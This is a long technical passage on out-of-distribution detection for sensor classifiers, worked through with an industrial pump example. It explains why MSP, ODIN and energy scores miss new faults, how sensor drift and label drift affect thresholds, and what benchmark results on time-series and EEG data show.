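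Suppose the pump's network has 64 features, and one measures vibration at half the speed of rotation, which a loose mounting can cause. If this feature does not help separate the three known classes, its weight may be zero for all three. A loose mounting could then make the feature ten times as large without changing any logit.

With 64 features and three classes, the null space has at least 61 dimensions. If a new fault shifted the features in a random direction, on average only about 5% (3/64) of the shift's squared length would affect the logits. MSP is insensitive to one more dimension because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities. ODIN is a partial exception because its perturbation depends on gradients through the earlier layers, which can differ between two inputs with identical logits.

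Real faults do not shift features in random directions, so these numbers measure the possible loss rather than the actual loss. A shift outside the null space may also have little effect. Isaac-Medina and colleagues show that the smallest possible change in the logits is the length of the shift times the smallest singular value of W.

One attempt to reduce the problem was to retrain classifiers with an extra linear layer that compresses the features. The classifiers already used VOS, which trains on artificial outliers and scores inputs by their energy. On CIFAR-10, the original 128 features leave a null space of 118 dimensions.

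| Features before the last layer | Null space of the last layer | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 128 (original) | 118 | 33.3% |
| 96 | 86 | 29.9% |
| 64 | 54 | 31.2% |
| 32 | 22 | 35.7% |
| 10 | 0 | 37.2% |

The last row is the worst, but it should be the best if the null space were the main cause of missed detections. In a test on 100 ImageNet classes with a different training method, removing the null space lowered the FPR95 from 40.0% to 35.6%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of a few points may be chance.

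There is also reason to doubt the explanation, because two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one, which still produces only 10 logits. The extra layer cannot let more directions of the original 128 features affect the logits, so any benefit must come from its effect on training. Adding a penalty that raises the smallest singular value lowered the 96-feature network's FPR95 to 25.5%, the best VOS result on CIFAR-10. On the 100 ImageNet classes, the same kind of penalty without the extra layer raised the FPR95 to 65.9%.

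An engineer who has recordings of a fault left out of training can estimate δ by subtracting the average features of the most similar known class from the fault's average features. If δ is large but Wᵀδ is small, the features distinguish the fault from that class, but the last layer removes most of the difference. A score based on the features, such as the Mahalanobis distance, may then detect the fault.

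Sometimes a network's features lack the information needed to recognize a new class. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, and found that the features of dogs almost completely overlapped with those of cats. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 53.7% on the dogs. They also trained linear classifiers on the features of both known and new ImageNet objects to tell the two apart. Even for their largest network, the AUROC stayed more than five points below 100%. They call this gap irreducible for any feature-based method. That claim is too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might find a difference that a linear one cannot.

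### Rankings that do not carry over

Each score fails on different inputs, so the best one depends on the test. Tajwar and colleagues showed how extreme this can be with two simple datasets that had two measurements per input. In the first, the OOD points lay far beyond the known classes, and MSP had an AUROC of 0%, while the distance to the nearest training point had 100%. In the second, the OOD points lay close to the boundary between the classes. MSP reached 100%, and the distance score fell to 32.5% because a few unusual ID points were close to the OOD ones.

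The amount of training data also changed which score did better in their tests on real images. The Mahalanobis distance had a higher AUROC than ODIN on 12 of 16 pairs of datasets with the full training sets, but on only 3 with a tenth of the data, probably because estimating the spread of the features takes many examples. The result with less data is more relevant to a rare pump fault with few recordings.

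Averages can hide how a score's performance depends on the kind of OOD data. *RankOOD* (2025) gives a per-dataset breakdown of the ImageNet-200 results described earlier. MSP's AUROC is about three points higher than ODIN's on both near-OOD datasets and one to two points lower on all three far-OOD datasets.

#### The effect of the training recipe

The ranking of detectors can change even between networks with the same architecture and training data. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks and found that none was best on all of them. The networks were all trained on ImageNet, but with different methods, such as altering the images, using adversarial examples or training for longer.

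They also tested the common belief that a more accurate classifier is a better detector. Up to the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50, 76.2%, the average AUROC tended to rise with accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level the correlation was −0.08, so accuracy was almost no help in predicting detection performance, though some detectors, such as ReAct, which clips unusually large features, got clearly worse as accuracy rose. Li and colleagues saw a similar change across 54 networks of various designs. The AUROC of MSP rose roughly in line with accuracy at first, but varied much more above about 75% accuracy when the OOD images showed new ImageNet objects.

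Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline partly to training methods that blend images or paste parts of one into another. These methods improve accuracy but narrow the range of the largest logits, so ID and OOD scores overlap more. Detectors that use the network's outputs got worse by more than those that use the geometry or statistics of its features. If an engineer retrains the pump's classifier with such methods and its accuracy improves, the old comparison of MSP, energy and ODIN no longer applies.

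#### New classes or a new appearance?

Many benchmarks take their OOD images from a different source than the ID images, so a detector can do well by responding to differences in style without detecting that the objects are new. To separate these effects, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky assembled 31,807 images of 637 new classes from the same original collection as ImageNet, removing ambiguous cases by hand. They compared nine detectors on 13 network architectures.

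On these images, newer detectors offered very little improvement over MSP. Compared with MSP, they were also more sensitive to covariate shift than to semantic shift. One experiment compared new objects with artistic renditions of known objects, matched by their distance from the nearest ImageNet photograph. Energy and other newer scores reacted more strongly to the renditions than to the new objects. The distance came from a separate network, so the quality of the matching depends on how well that network measures similarity.

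In another example, zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich left the classifier's label unchanged, but the scores of ReAct and ViM, which combines features with logits, marked the zoomed photograph as much less familiar. The detectors also responded strongly to covariate shift when the networks were random and untrained, so part of their response cannot come from what a network has learned about the classes.

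This agrees with the earlier finding by Hsu and colleagues that ODIN was better than MSP at detecting sketches of known objects but worse at detecting new objects. A maintenance crew could easily repeat this flaw in the benchmarks by testing a detector on faults recorded at another plant with different sensors. A high AUROC might then reflect only the change of sensors.

The engineer can avoid this by testing each shift separately. The test for semantic shift would use a fault left out of training but recorded by the same sensors, under the same speeds and loads, as the known classes. The test for covariate shift would use a known condition recorded by a different sensor. A score that does well only on the second test mainly detects sensor changes, and the crew should not rely on it to find new faults.

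## What goes wrong when the data change over time

The failures in the previous section can occur on a detector's first day of use. Others appear only as the data change, even if the classifier, score and threshold stay the same. Some of these later failures follow from the formulas and apply to every classifier. The rest depend on the machine, its sensors and the network, so an engineer has to measure them.

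### Outdated thresholds

Suppose the negative energy of the pump's ID windows follows a normal distribution with a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 2. The threshold that accepts 95% of them is 11 − 1.645 × 2 = 7.71. A new fault produces scores with a mean of 7 and the same standard deviation, so the detector flags 64% of its windows. The table shows what happens if the scores shift while the threshold stays fixed.

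| Change in the scores | False alarms | New fault detected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 64% | 92% |
| All fall by 2 | 26% | 91% | 92% |
| All rise by 2 | 0.4% | 26% | 92% |
| Only the ID scores fall by 2 | 26% | 64% | 76% |

If all scores fall, the crew gets about 22,000 false alarms a day instead of 4,320, and will notice. If all scores rise, the crew gets only about 350. The detector then misses almost three quarters of the new fault's windows, even though the drop in false alarms makes it seem to have improved. Few alarms therefore don't prove that the process is stable.

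In the second and third rows, the ranking of the scores is unchanged, so moving the threshold by 2 would restore the original rates. In the last row, the ranking is worse, so lowering the threshold to 5.71 would bring false alarms back to 5% but reduce detection of the fault to 26%.

The average score can also stay at 11 while the spread grows. If the standard deviation rises to 3, 14% of ID windows fall below 7.71, but a chart of the daily average would show nothing unusual.

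*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) set thresholds on training data for a 10% false-alarm rate and measured a rate of 19.4% on in-distribution test data, averaged over 96 settings. Correcting for a change in the mean of the features did not help, because the change was in their variance. The inputs were images, text and documents rather than sensor readings. Part of the gap may come from setting the thresholds on training data, which would raise false alarms even if the data did not change over time.

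### Changes in the sensor

A sensor's gain is the factor by which it converts a physical quantity into a reading. Suppose the pump's classifier is a ReLU network without biases, so no layer adds a constant. Doubling the input doubles every layer's output, including the logits. If the accelerometer's gain doubles, logits of 2, 1 and 0 therefore become 4, 2 and 0. MSP rises from 0.67 to 0.87 and the negative energy from 2.4 to 4.1, although the window contains no new evidence about the motor. If the gain halves instead, MSP falls to 0.51, and a healthy motor may set off false alarms. With biases, the scaling is no longer exact, but the ReLU theorem still applies to very large gains.

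An offset adds the same amount b to every reading. A first-layer unit with weights w receives an extra input of b · Σw, so the offset has no effect on it only if its weights sum to zero. The effect on the scores depends on the network. If the offset adds 1 to the logit for "worn bearing", the logits (2, 1, 0) become (2, 2, 0). MSP falls from 0.67 to 0.47, which makes the input look more out-of-distribution, but the negative energy rises from 2.4 to 2.8, which makes it look less so, as with pump window C.

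Added noise spreads out the logits of windows that would otherwise be identical. If it moves the top logit in the same example up or down by 1 with equal probability, the average MSP falls from 0.67 to 0.63, while the average negative energy rises from 2.41 to 2.52. Logit noise that averages to zero can never lower the average negative energy, because the log of a sum of exponentials is a convex function. But noise in the readings may not average to zero by the time it reaches the logits, because ReLU units pass positive values and block negative ones, so its effect on a real network has to be measured.

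Normalising each window to the same mean and standard deviation removes any drift in gain or offset, but also hides changes in the vibration level, as noted earlier. It can also create drift in the classifier's input when the sensor has not changed. Suppose the motor's vibration has a standard deviation of 0.2 g and the sensor's noise 0.04 g. After normalisation, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.20. If the pump then runs at a lower load and the vibration drops to 0.05 g, the noise in the classifier's input rises to 0.62.

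### What gas sensors show over months and years

Some of the best public records of sensor drift come from metal-oxide gas sensors, whose electrical resistance changes when a gas reaches their surface. *Long-term drift behavior in metal oxide gas sensor arrays* (Wörner, Eimler and Pein-Hackelbusch, 2025) reports a year of recordings from 62 of these sensors under controlled conditions. Before each sample, the researchers measured the resistance in clean air. Within a day, this baseline had a standard deviation of 0.4% to 1.2% of its mean, depending on the sensor. Over the year, the standard deviation was 26% to 41% of the mean.

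The sensors' stability within a day was almost uncorrelated with their stability over the year (−0.08), so a short acceptance test would not have shown which sensors to trust. Wörner and colleagues distinguish first-order drift, which is ageing and contamination of the sensor material, from second-order drift, which comes from uncontrolled changes in conditions such as temperature and humidity. Replacing the sensor would fix only first-order drift.

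Drift can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. *Chemical gas sensor array dataset* (Fonollosa, Rodríguez-Luján and Huerta, 2015) describes 13,910 measurements of six gases, taken with the same 16 sensors over 36 months and divided into ten batches by date. *Drift-Robust Lightweight Deep Learning on Open Gas Sensor Benchmarks* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small network trained on the first batch was 92.6% accurate on held-out measurements from that batch but averaged 38.7% on the nine later ones, where random guessing would give about 17%.

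This happened even though Kim and colleagues subtracted each sensor's median within every batch to remove slow drift, and scaled every measurement to the same length to reduce differences in gain. These steps may have caused some drift of their own. Toluene makes up 17% of the first batch, is absent from the third to the fifth, and makes up 20% of the sixth. The median therefore changes from batch to batch even if the sensors do not, and subtracting it shifts the measurements by different amounts. Accuracy did fall, but the experiment does not show how much of the fall comes from ageing sensors.

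Drift can also make results look too good. *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations* (Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues, 2021) examines a separate 16-month record from a wind tunnel. The experimenters had measured the ten gases in blocks, often weeks apart. A simple classifier identified the gas with 94.3% accuracy from the first tenth of a second of each trial, about 20 seconds before any gas was released. It had learned the sensors' baseline readings from the weeks when each gas was in use.

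Subtracting the initial baseline, a standard correction, reduced accuracy to chance at the start of the trial. But five seconds later, still before the gas release, accuracy was clearly above chance again because the short-term drift within a trial also differed between blocks. Dennler and colleagues then selected three gases recorded close together in time and the sensors least affected by drift. With the correction, accuracy on this subset stayed near chance before the release and rose to just over 60% afterwards, compared with nearly 100% on the full dataset. The selected sensors were probably also less exposed to the gas, so drift may not explain the whole difference.

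Change over time can also distort tests of OOD detectors. If all recordings of a pump fault come from one week, a detector may get a high AUROC by picking up other differences in that week's data rather than the fault. A change of sensors can have the same effect.

The effect of time is also hard to isolate in practice. *HAROOD* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026), a benchmark for recognising human activities from wearable and similar sensors, tests changes over time separately from changes of person, sensor position and dataset. But on a machine in use, a later recording often also involves a different operator or a refitted sensor.

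### Changes that leave the readings as they were

The link between readings and labels can change while the readings keep the same distribution. Suppose the maintenance crew starts labeling bearings as worn at a level of roughness it used to accept. The motor produces the same windows as before, but some of the classifier's "normal" labels are now wrong. The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) calls a change in this link real drift and a change in the readings virtual drift.

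No score computed from the readings can detect real drift if the distribution of the readings stays the same. Let s(X) be any such score, A any set of values (for example, all those below the threshold), and s⁻¹(A) the set of windows whose scores lie in A. Then

P_after(s(X) ∈ A) = P_after(X ∈ s⁻¹(A))

= P_before(X ∈ s⁻¹(A)) = P_before(s(X) ∈ A)

The second line follows from the first because the readings have the same distribution before and after the change. The detector therefore flags the same number of windows as before, on average. X can also stand for a whole sequence of windows, so if the distribution of sequences is unchanged, the proof also covers daily averages, batch tests and any other function of the readings.

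As expected, experiments show that label-free detectors can miss a change in the labels when the inputs stay the same. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested detectors for prior-fitted networks, which are pretrained classifiers for tabular data. In one experiment, they swapped the class labels of the test data without changing the inputs. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points, but on nine of ten datasets the AUROC of their own detector stayed within 0.03 of its value without any shift. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports exactly zero change in all of its label-free measures under the same kind of drift.

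Only data from real machines can show how often such pure cases occur. A mechanical change usually affects the vibration at least a little, and a detector may respond to that. In the tenth dataset tested by Nguyen and colleagues, the swap slightly changed which inputs entered the test, and the AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.79. Such an alarm shows that the readings have changed, but not whether the meaning of the labels has changed too.

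### Changed class frequencies

The stream can also change because a known class becomes more common, even if no single window is unusual. Suppose the threshold flags 4% of normal windows and 24% of windows with worn bearings, a rarer class with lower scores. If bearings are worn in 5% of windows, the detector flags 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 24% = 5% overall. If several bearings age together and the share rises to 40%, it flags 12%, and the average score falls. The extra alarms come from a known class, so an engineer who looks for new faults to explain them will find none.

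This effect is visible only when the classes differ enough. Nguyen and colleagues changed the class proportions in the same ten datasets but kept the inputs within each class the same. Their detector detected the change on seven of them, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 1.00, although accuracy barely moved. It missed the change on two datasets whose classes overlap heavily, because a new mixture of such classes looks much like the old one.

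Checking accuracy on labelled windows does not remove the ambiguity. If a classifier gets 98% of normal windows and 80% of worn-bearing windows right, its overall accuracy falls from 97.1% to 90.8% when the share of worn-bearing windows rises from 5% to 40%, even though its accuracy on each class has not changed. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, therefore monitor the accuracy within each class. In their tests, this caused no excess false alarms when only the class frequencies changed, whereas detectors based on the overall error rate did.

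### Order and dependence

MSP, ODIN and the energy score rate each window separately, so shuffling a day's windows would not change any score. They therefore do not flag an abnormal sequence of normal windows. If a faulty pressure switch starts and stops the pump every few seconds, each window may show ordinary running, starting or stopping, all of which the training data include, and only the pattern across windows is abnormal. This limit follows mathematically from scoring windows separately, and it applies only to patterns that span more than one window.

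Neighbouring windows also resemble each other when nothing has changed. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) calls this temporal dependence with a fixed concept. In the simplest model, a first-order autoregression or AR(1), each score's deviation from the mean is ρ times the previous deviation plus fresh noise. If n scores have a standard deviation of σ, the variance of their average is approximately

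(σ² / n) · (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.9 the last factor is 19, so 10,000 scores carry roughly as much information about the mean as 530 independent ones. An engineer who ignores this and runs a standard test for a change in the mean, with a nominal 5% false-alarm rate, will get a false alarm about 65% of the time on a stable pump.

Dependence between scores bunches false alarms together, though the long-run share of windows that fall below the threshold stays the same. If the scores follow this model and a normal distribution, the window after a false alarm is itself a false alarm 64% of the time, compared with 5% for independent scores. The pump's 4,320 false alarms a day would arrive in about 1,600 runs. A rule that waits for three alarms in a row therefore protects the crew from false alarms much less than it would if the scores were independent.

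Real pump scores will not follow an AR(1) model exactly, so the engineer has to estimate their correlation from held-out data. *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024) found that its detector could raise alarms constantly on autocorrelated data unless it corrected for the correlation. *CaDrift* (2026) reports that three popular generators of artificial drifting data produce no serial correlation, so tests that use them would not reveal this weakness.

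Drift is also harder to define when data points depend on one another. If a stable process swings slowly, any recording shorter than one swing will appear to drift. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) argue in *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data* that the usual definitions of drift need major changes for such data.

### Gradual and recurring change

Suppose wear lowers the pump's average ID score by 0.01 a day, from 11 to 9 over 200 days. With the old threshold, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 8% after 50 days, 13% after 100 and 26% after 200. The daily rise never exceeds 0.2 percentage points, so, as with the worn coupling, there may be no single moment when the data become OOD.

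This matters for methods that compare each period with the one before. *Temp-SCONE* (Naiknaware, Singh and colleagues, 2025) defines temporal shift by how much the share of known-class inputs with confidence below a threshold changes from one time step to the next. Naiknaware and Sekeh fix their detector's threshold at the first time step and penalise similar step-to-step changes during training. In the wear example, a method that tolerated changes of up to one percentage point per day would never detect a shift, although the false-alarm rate grows fivefold. Comparing each day with the original calibration data would reveal the shift.

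Recurring changes, such as seasons, cause a different problem. If the training data come only from summer, the first winter may look OOD because the lubricant is thicker, and the alarms stop in spring without any repair. If the training and calibration data cover a full year, winter windows are ID, but false alarms may still be concentrated in winter. A false alarm rate of 1% for nine months and 17% for the three winter months averages 5%, so the detector meets a 5% target over the year, but the winter crew learns to ignore its alarms.

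### Harmful and harmless drift

Many shifts, even large ones, are harmless. If the correct label for each input stays the same, drift reduces accuracy only when it moves a greater share of inputs into the region where the classifier makes mistakes. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) therefore argues that alarms should distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones, rather than distinguish covariate shifts from changes in class frequencies.

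MSP and energy are poor at detecting shifts in whole batches of inputs. Nguyen and colleagues tested them on batches of 128, with thresholds set to give false alarms on 5% of unshifted batches. The table shows five of the 14 shifts they tested.

| Dataset | Change in accuracy (points) | Batches flagged, MSP | Batches flagged, energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | +9.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon Reviews | −1.5 | 22% | 23% |
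| Credit Default | −2.8 | 45% | 100% |
| UCI Heart Disease | −15.6 | 74% | 66% |
| Covertype | −83.5 | 100% | 50% |

MSP and energy both flagged every batch from Adult Income, where the classifier had become more accurate. Energy missed half the batches from Covertype, where the classifier had almost completely failed. MSP flagged an average of 55% of batches and energy 70% across the seven shifts that raised accuracy or lowered it by less than 4.8 points. Across the seven harmful shifts, MSP flagged 95% and energy 88%. Alarms were therefore more likely after a harmful shift, but an alarm did not reliably indicate one.

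Better scores can improve on this only up to a point, because harmless drift and real outliers can produce identical streams. Balachandran proves this and derives the resulting limit on detection. Suppose 500 of 10,000 windows are OOD and look exactly like the most unusual tenth of ID windows. That tenth contains 950 of the 9,500 ID windows, so 1,450 windows look alike. Harmless drift could have produced the same stream with no OOD windows. A detector that must keep false alarms at 10% even in that case can flag at most 1,000 windows, so it catches at most 1,000/1,450, or 69%, of the OOD windows on average. Labels for some of the windows would show whether the stream contains OOD windows or only harmless drift.

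### Measuring temporal shift

When accuracy falls over time, either the classifier is out of date or the new data are harder to classify. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, separate the two by training a fresh classifier for each period. If A(t, τ) is the accuracy at time τ of a classifier trained at time t, their Temporal Transfer Ratio is

g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ)

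with values above 1 counted as 1. Suppose the pump's January classifier is 85% accurate in April, when a fresh one would reach 95%, and 76% accurate in July, when a fresh one would reach only 80%. The ratio is 0.89 in April and 0.95 in July. July has the lower accuracy, but retraining would help more in April.

Three further measures build on these accuracies:

- The Temporal Adaptation Score divides the old classifier's average accuracy over several later periods by the average accuracy of the fresh ones.
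- The Stability Horizon is the largest number of periods h for which g(t, t + h) is at least some tolerance δ.
- The Drift Horizon is the first period at which the accumulated changes in accuracy since training, each reduced by a small allowance for random variation, exceed a limit.

The Stability Horizon takes the largest h, so if a pump classifier trained in winter fails in summer and recovers the next winter, the horizon includes the summer too. The Drift Horizon uses the absolute change in accuracy, so an improvement also counts as drift. It also doesn't adjust for harder data.

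The results also depend heavily on the settings. For a model that classifies satellite images, Iovine and colleagues report an average Stability Horizon of 5.1 years, but with δ = 0.6, which allows the model to lose 40% of the achievable accuracy. The average Drift Horizon was 6.4 years. For eight of the ten training years, however, the model did not reach the limit within the six years observed, and the calculation used a placeholder value of 7.

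All four measures need labels, and all except the Drift Horizon also need a new classifier for every period. They can evaluate a past deployment but cannot detect problems during one. The share of windows with confidence below a fixed threshold can be computed every day without labels, but it also changes with class frequencies and harmless drift.

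## What tests on sensor and time-series data have found

Most published detection rates for MSP, ODIN and the energy score come from tests on photographs. Researchers have run fewer tests on sensor data. Some of these hold out a class, some change how the signal is measured, and hardly any follow the same equipment over time. A method's result in one kind of test is weak evidence of how it will perform in the others.

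### New classes from the same sensors

For a maintenance crew watching for an unknown fault, the most relevant tests hold out a class and keep the sensors the same. Gungor and colleagues ran such a test on 13 public datasets of multivariate time series, including handwriting, hand gestures and racket sports. In each dataset, they trained a classifier on the first half of the classes and tested it on equal numbers of unseen examples from both halves. Because the sensors and sampling rate were the same for both halves, the test measured only semantic shift.

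They compared a residual network with one-dimensional convolutions, a transformer, and an LSTM, which reads a series one step at a time. Detection was clearly worst with the LSTM and best on average with the residual network. MSP and the energy score were among the methods they found unreliable on time series. The best results came from deep feature modelling, which scores an input by how poorly its internal features fit those of the known classes. Nilesh Ahuja, a co-author, had earlier helped develop this method, but other groups have since found a similar advantage for scores based on features.

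Detection was generally poor. Gungor and colleagues tried seven ways of altering the training data for contrastive learning, which trains a network to give matching examples similar features. The best of the seven gave an average AUROC of 63.4% across the detectors on the datasets they selected for this comparison. Contrastive learning raised the average AUROC by 4.3% over ordinary cross-entropy training, but it made little difference to MSP and ODIN.

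Some of the weakness probably comes from the classifiers. Seven of the 13 datasets have fewer than 200 training examples, even before half the classes are removed, and the handwriting dataset has 150 examples for 26 classes. The residual networks were 73.7% accurate on average. Detection tended to be better where accuracy was higher, with a correlation of 0.71 for the energy score and 0.89 for deep feature modelling. For MSP the correlation was 0.49, which could easily be chance if each of the 13 datasets counts as one point. An engineer with thousands of windows per class might therefore get better results, at least from the energy score.

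#### A brain-computer interface

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Asynchronous Motor Imagery Brain-Computer Interfaces*, also held out classes. (This is not the Liu who led the work on the energy score.) A brain-computer interface turns electrical activity measured on the scalp (EEG) into commands. The classifier in this study recognised two commands, which users gave by imagining moving their left or right hand. The unknown inputs came from the same people imagining moving their feet or, in one of the two datasets, their tongue.

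The classifier received two-second windows, with a new one every eighth of a second. A separate network first filtered out windows in which the user was resting. The table gives the AUROC for the remaining windows, averaged over the people in each dataset.

| Score | Nine people, feet and tongue unknown | Four people, feet unknown |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 50.4% | 56.1% |
| ODIN | 49.7% | 55.1% |
| Energy | 50.1% | 53.8% |
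| Feature density | 69.0% | 81.4% |
| Change between neighbouring windows | 67.7% | 78.7% |
| TempDens (energy, density and change combined) | 69.9% | 85.7% |

MSP, ODIN and energy detected unknown movements at or just above chance. Feature density, which measures how close an input's features are to those of the training data, did much better on the same network. The network's features therefore contained information about the unknown movements that the logit-based scores did not capture. The last layer can lose such information when it keeps only what separates the known classes.

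The three logit-based scores had such similar results for a mathematical reason. With two known classes, let d be the gap between the larger and the smaller logit, and let m be their mean. Then

MSP = 1 / [1 + exp(−d)]

ODIN without the perturbation = 1 / [1 + exp(−d/T)]

negative energy = m + log [exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2)]

In a two-class classifier, all three scores rise with the gap between the two logits. MSP and ODIN without input perturbation therefore rank inputs identically at any temperature, and energy gives the same ranking if the mean logit is the same for every input. Ordinary training tends to keep the mean logit nearly constant, so all three scores can rank inputs almost identically. In a variant that also used features from recent windows, MSP and ODIN both had an average AUROC of 50.33% on the first dataset. Four of the 13 datasets used by Gungor and colleagues also have only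 two known classes after the split. The scores can differ more on a pump classifier with three classes.

Performance also varied widely between people, which the averages don't show. On the first dataset, the AUROC of MSP ranged from 42% for one person to 69% for another, and that of TempDens from 51% to 92%. If machines vary as much as people do, a test on one pump won't reliably predict performance on another.

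The word "temporal" in the title refers to fractions of a second. TempDens includes the quantity

‖f_t − 2f_{t−1} + f_{t−2}‖

where f_t is the list of features for the current window and the other two terms come from the two windows before it. The quantity is near zero when the features change at a steady rate and large when they jump. Liu and colleagues expect known mental states to produce smooth changes and unknown ones to produce jumps. It would not help with slow drift, because neighbouring windows share 94% of their readings and months of sensor ageing hardly change anything between them. A loose mounting that rattles steadily for days might also produce smooth features.

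Adding energy to feature density lowered the AUROC on both datasets, for instance from 69.0% to 65.3% on the first. When the score also included the change between windows, adding energy made no real difference on the first dataset but raised the AUROC on the second from 80.5% to 85.7%. The second dataset has only four people, so that gain may not hold for other people.

### Tests that replace the whole dataset

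Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026), in *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used a much larger change. They took 158 datasets from two public archives, one of single-channel (univariate) series and one of multichannel (multivariate) series. They used each dataset in turn as the known data and the others in its archive as OOD data. They call two datasets near if both contain the same kind of signal, such as electrocardiograms (ECGs), and far otherwise.

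The table compares MSP with the Mahalanobis distance, both computed from ordinary classifiers trained with cross-entropy. It gives the AUROC for near pairs and for far pairs, with the far pairs split by type of signal.

| Comparison | MSP, univariate | Mahalanobis, univariate | MSP, multivariate | Mahalanobis, multivariate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near, all signals | 54.5% | 91.9% | 55.2% | 87.6% |
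| Far, human activity | 55.7% | 97.0% | 49.2% | 88.5% |
| Far, audio | 43.4% | 74.7% | 14.8% | 99.9% |
| Far, motion | 42.2% | 84.9% | 72.6% | 98.4% |
| Far, ECG | 70.0% | 97.0% | 32.2% | 91.2% |
| Far, spectra | 38.8% | 99.6% | 39.0% | 92.3% |
| Far, other | 49.9% | 95.8% | 61.0% | 82.8% |

MSP was below 50% in eight of the twelve far comparisons, although an ECG and a sound recording could hardly be more different.

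#### How a score can do worse than chance

An AUROC below 50% means that the classifier is usually more confident about the unfamiliar data than about its own test data. One possible cause is that the known data are hard to classify, so even familiar inputs get low top probabilities. For example, one of the univariate datasets has 39 classes of speech sounds and only 214 training series, so a classifier trained on it probably has low confidence on most speech sounds.

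Unfamiliar data may push the logits far apart. Unless the software puts all datasets on the same scale, readings in different units can be many times larger than anything in training, and a ReLU network's confidence can then approach one. A simple signal with one strong feature can also raise confidence close to one, even if its readings are not large.

In the multivariate comparison with spectra, MSP had an AUROC of 39.0% and an FPR95 of 61.6%, so it flagged 38.4% of the OOD series at the usual threshold. Each flagged series scored below at least 95% of the known ones, so the flagged series contribute at least 0.384 × 0.95, or 36.5 percentage points, to the AUROC. That leaves at most 2.5 points for the 61.6% of OOD series that MSP accepted, which means that a random known series scored higher than an accepted OOD series at most about 4% of the time. MSP therefore scored most OOD series either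 below nearly all the known series or above nearly all of them.

Reversing the score is not a reliable fix for an AUROC below 50%, because it is not known in advance whether the score will rank the data backwards. On ECG data, MSP had an AUROC of 70% in the univariate archive and 32% in the multivariate one. Reversing the score would raise the second figure to 68% but lower the first to 30%.

Lunardi and colleagues tested energy only on networks trained with their own method, HyperTF, and did not report ODIN. HyperTF, which requires retraining, analyses each series over time and by frequency, and trains the network to place each class in its own direction on a sphere. On the multivariate archive, with unrelated series added to the training data, energy had an AUROC of 54% for both near and far pairs. MSP had 47% for near pairs and 49% for far pairs. With the same networks, an improved version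 of the Mahalanobis distance reached 98% and 97%.

Extreme logits cannot be the only cause of these failures, since HyperTF logits always lie between −40 and 40. Training an ordinary classifier to give low-confidence predictions on unrelated series, a form of outlier exposure, did not fix MSP's failures either. For near pairs, it raised the FPR95 from 67% to 73% on the univariate archive and from 63% to 76% on the multivariate one.

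#### Why these tests may flatter distance scores

The datasets have different lengths and numbers of channels, but a classifier needs inputs of one fixed size. Lunardi and colleagues therefore used linear interpolation to stretch or shrink every OOD series to the length of the known data. They dropped extra channels when an OOD series had too many and copied existing ones when it had too few.

These steps leave obvious traces. The multivariate archive includes a dataset of handwritten digits with 2 channels of 8 readings each, and another dataset with 963 channels of 144 readings each. To fit the first into the format of the second, the procedure stretches 8 readings to 144 and copies each channel about 480 times, which produces straight lines repeated hundreds of times. The Mahalanobis distance can probably detect such a series from these traces alone, regardless of its content.

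Researchers disagree about whether it is more realistic to test detectors on a different dataset or on classes held out of training. Gungor and colleagues argue that telling one dataset from another is too easy because time series from different sources differ so much. Lunardi and colleagues reply that holding out classes assumes identical sensors and recording conditions, which underrepresents the changes that occur in practice. Both objections are reasonable, but neither design represents replacing an accelerometer on the same pump, because holding out a class leaves the sensor unchanged and switching datasets changes the sensor, the machine and the task together.

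The Mahalanobis distance would therefore probably do worse on a pump than it did in the cross-dataset tests. The same criticism makes MSP's failure more worrying, because the test it failed should have been easy.

### Changed measurements in EEG

In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) altered existing recordings to isolate a change in measurement. They used two datasets. TUAB contains hospital EEGs from more than 2,300 people, which neurologists labelled normal or abnormal. CAUEEG has 1,122 people labelled as healthy, mildly impaired or demented. The classifier received two-second windows from 19 electrodes, each sampled 100 times a second.

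They made five kinds of change, most of them in several strengths:

- The signal had a higher sampling rate than the classifier expected. At 200 readings a second, one second of brain activity filled a two-second window, so all rhythms appeared at half their true frequency.
- Some or all of the 19 channels were in the wrong order, as if someone had plugged the electrodes into the wrong sockets.
- The voltages were measured against a different reference, such as a single electrode at the top of the head (Cz).
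- A high-pass filter removed slow activity.
- A low-pass filter removed fast activity.

Every altered window kept the label of its original, so no new class was involved. The table shows the AUROC for the strongest version of each graded change and for two of the three reference changes. Each cell gives the TUAB figure first, then the CAUEEG figure.

| Change | MSP | ODIN | Energy | ASH | Mahalanobis |
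|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling rate of 200 Hz | 38% / 47% | 38% / 50% | 45% / 53% | 52% / 66% | 65% / 64% |
| All channels shuffled | 53% / 41% | 53% / 44% | 39% / 48% | 46% / 58% | 78% / 80% |
| Reference at Cz | 52% / 28% | 52% / 31% | 44% / 23% | 60% / 37% | 85% / 93% |
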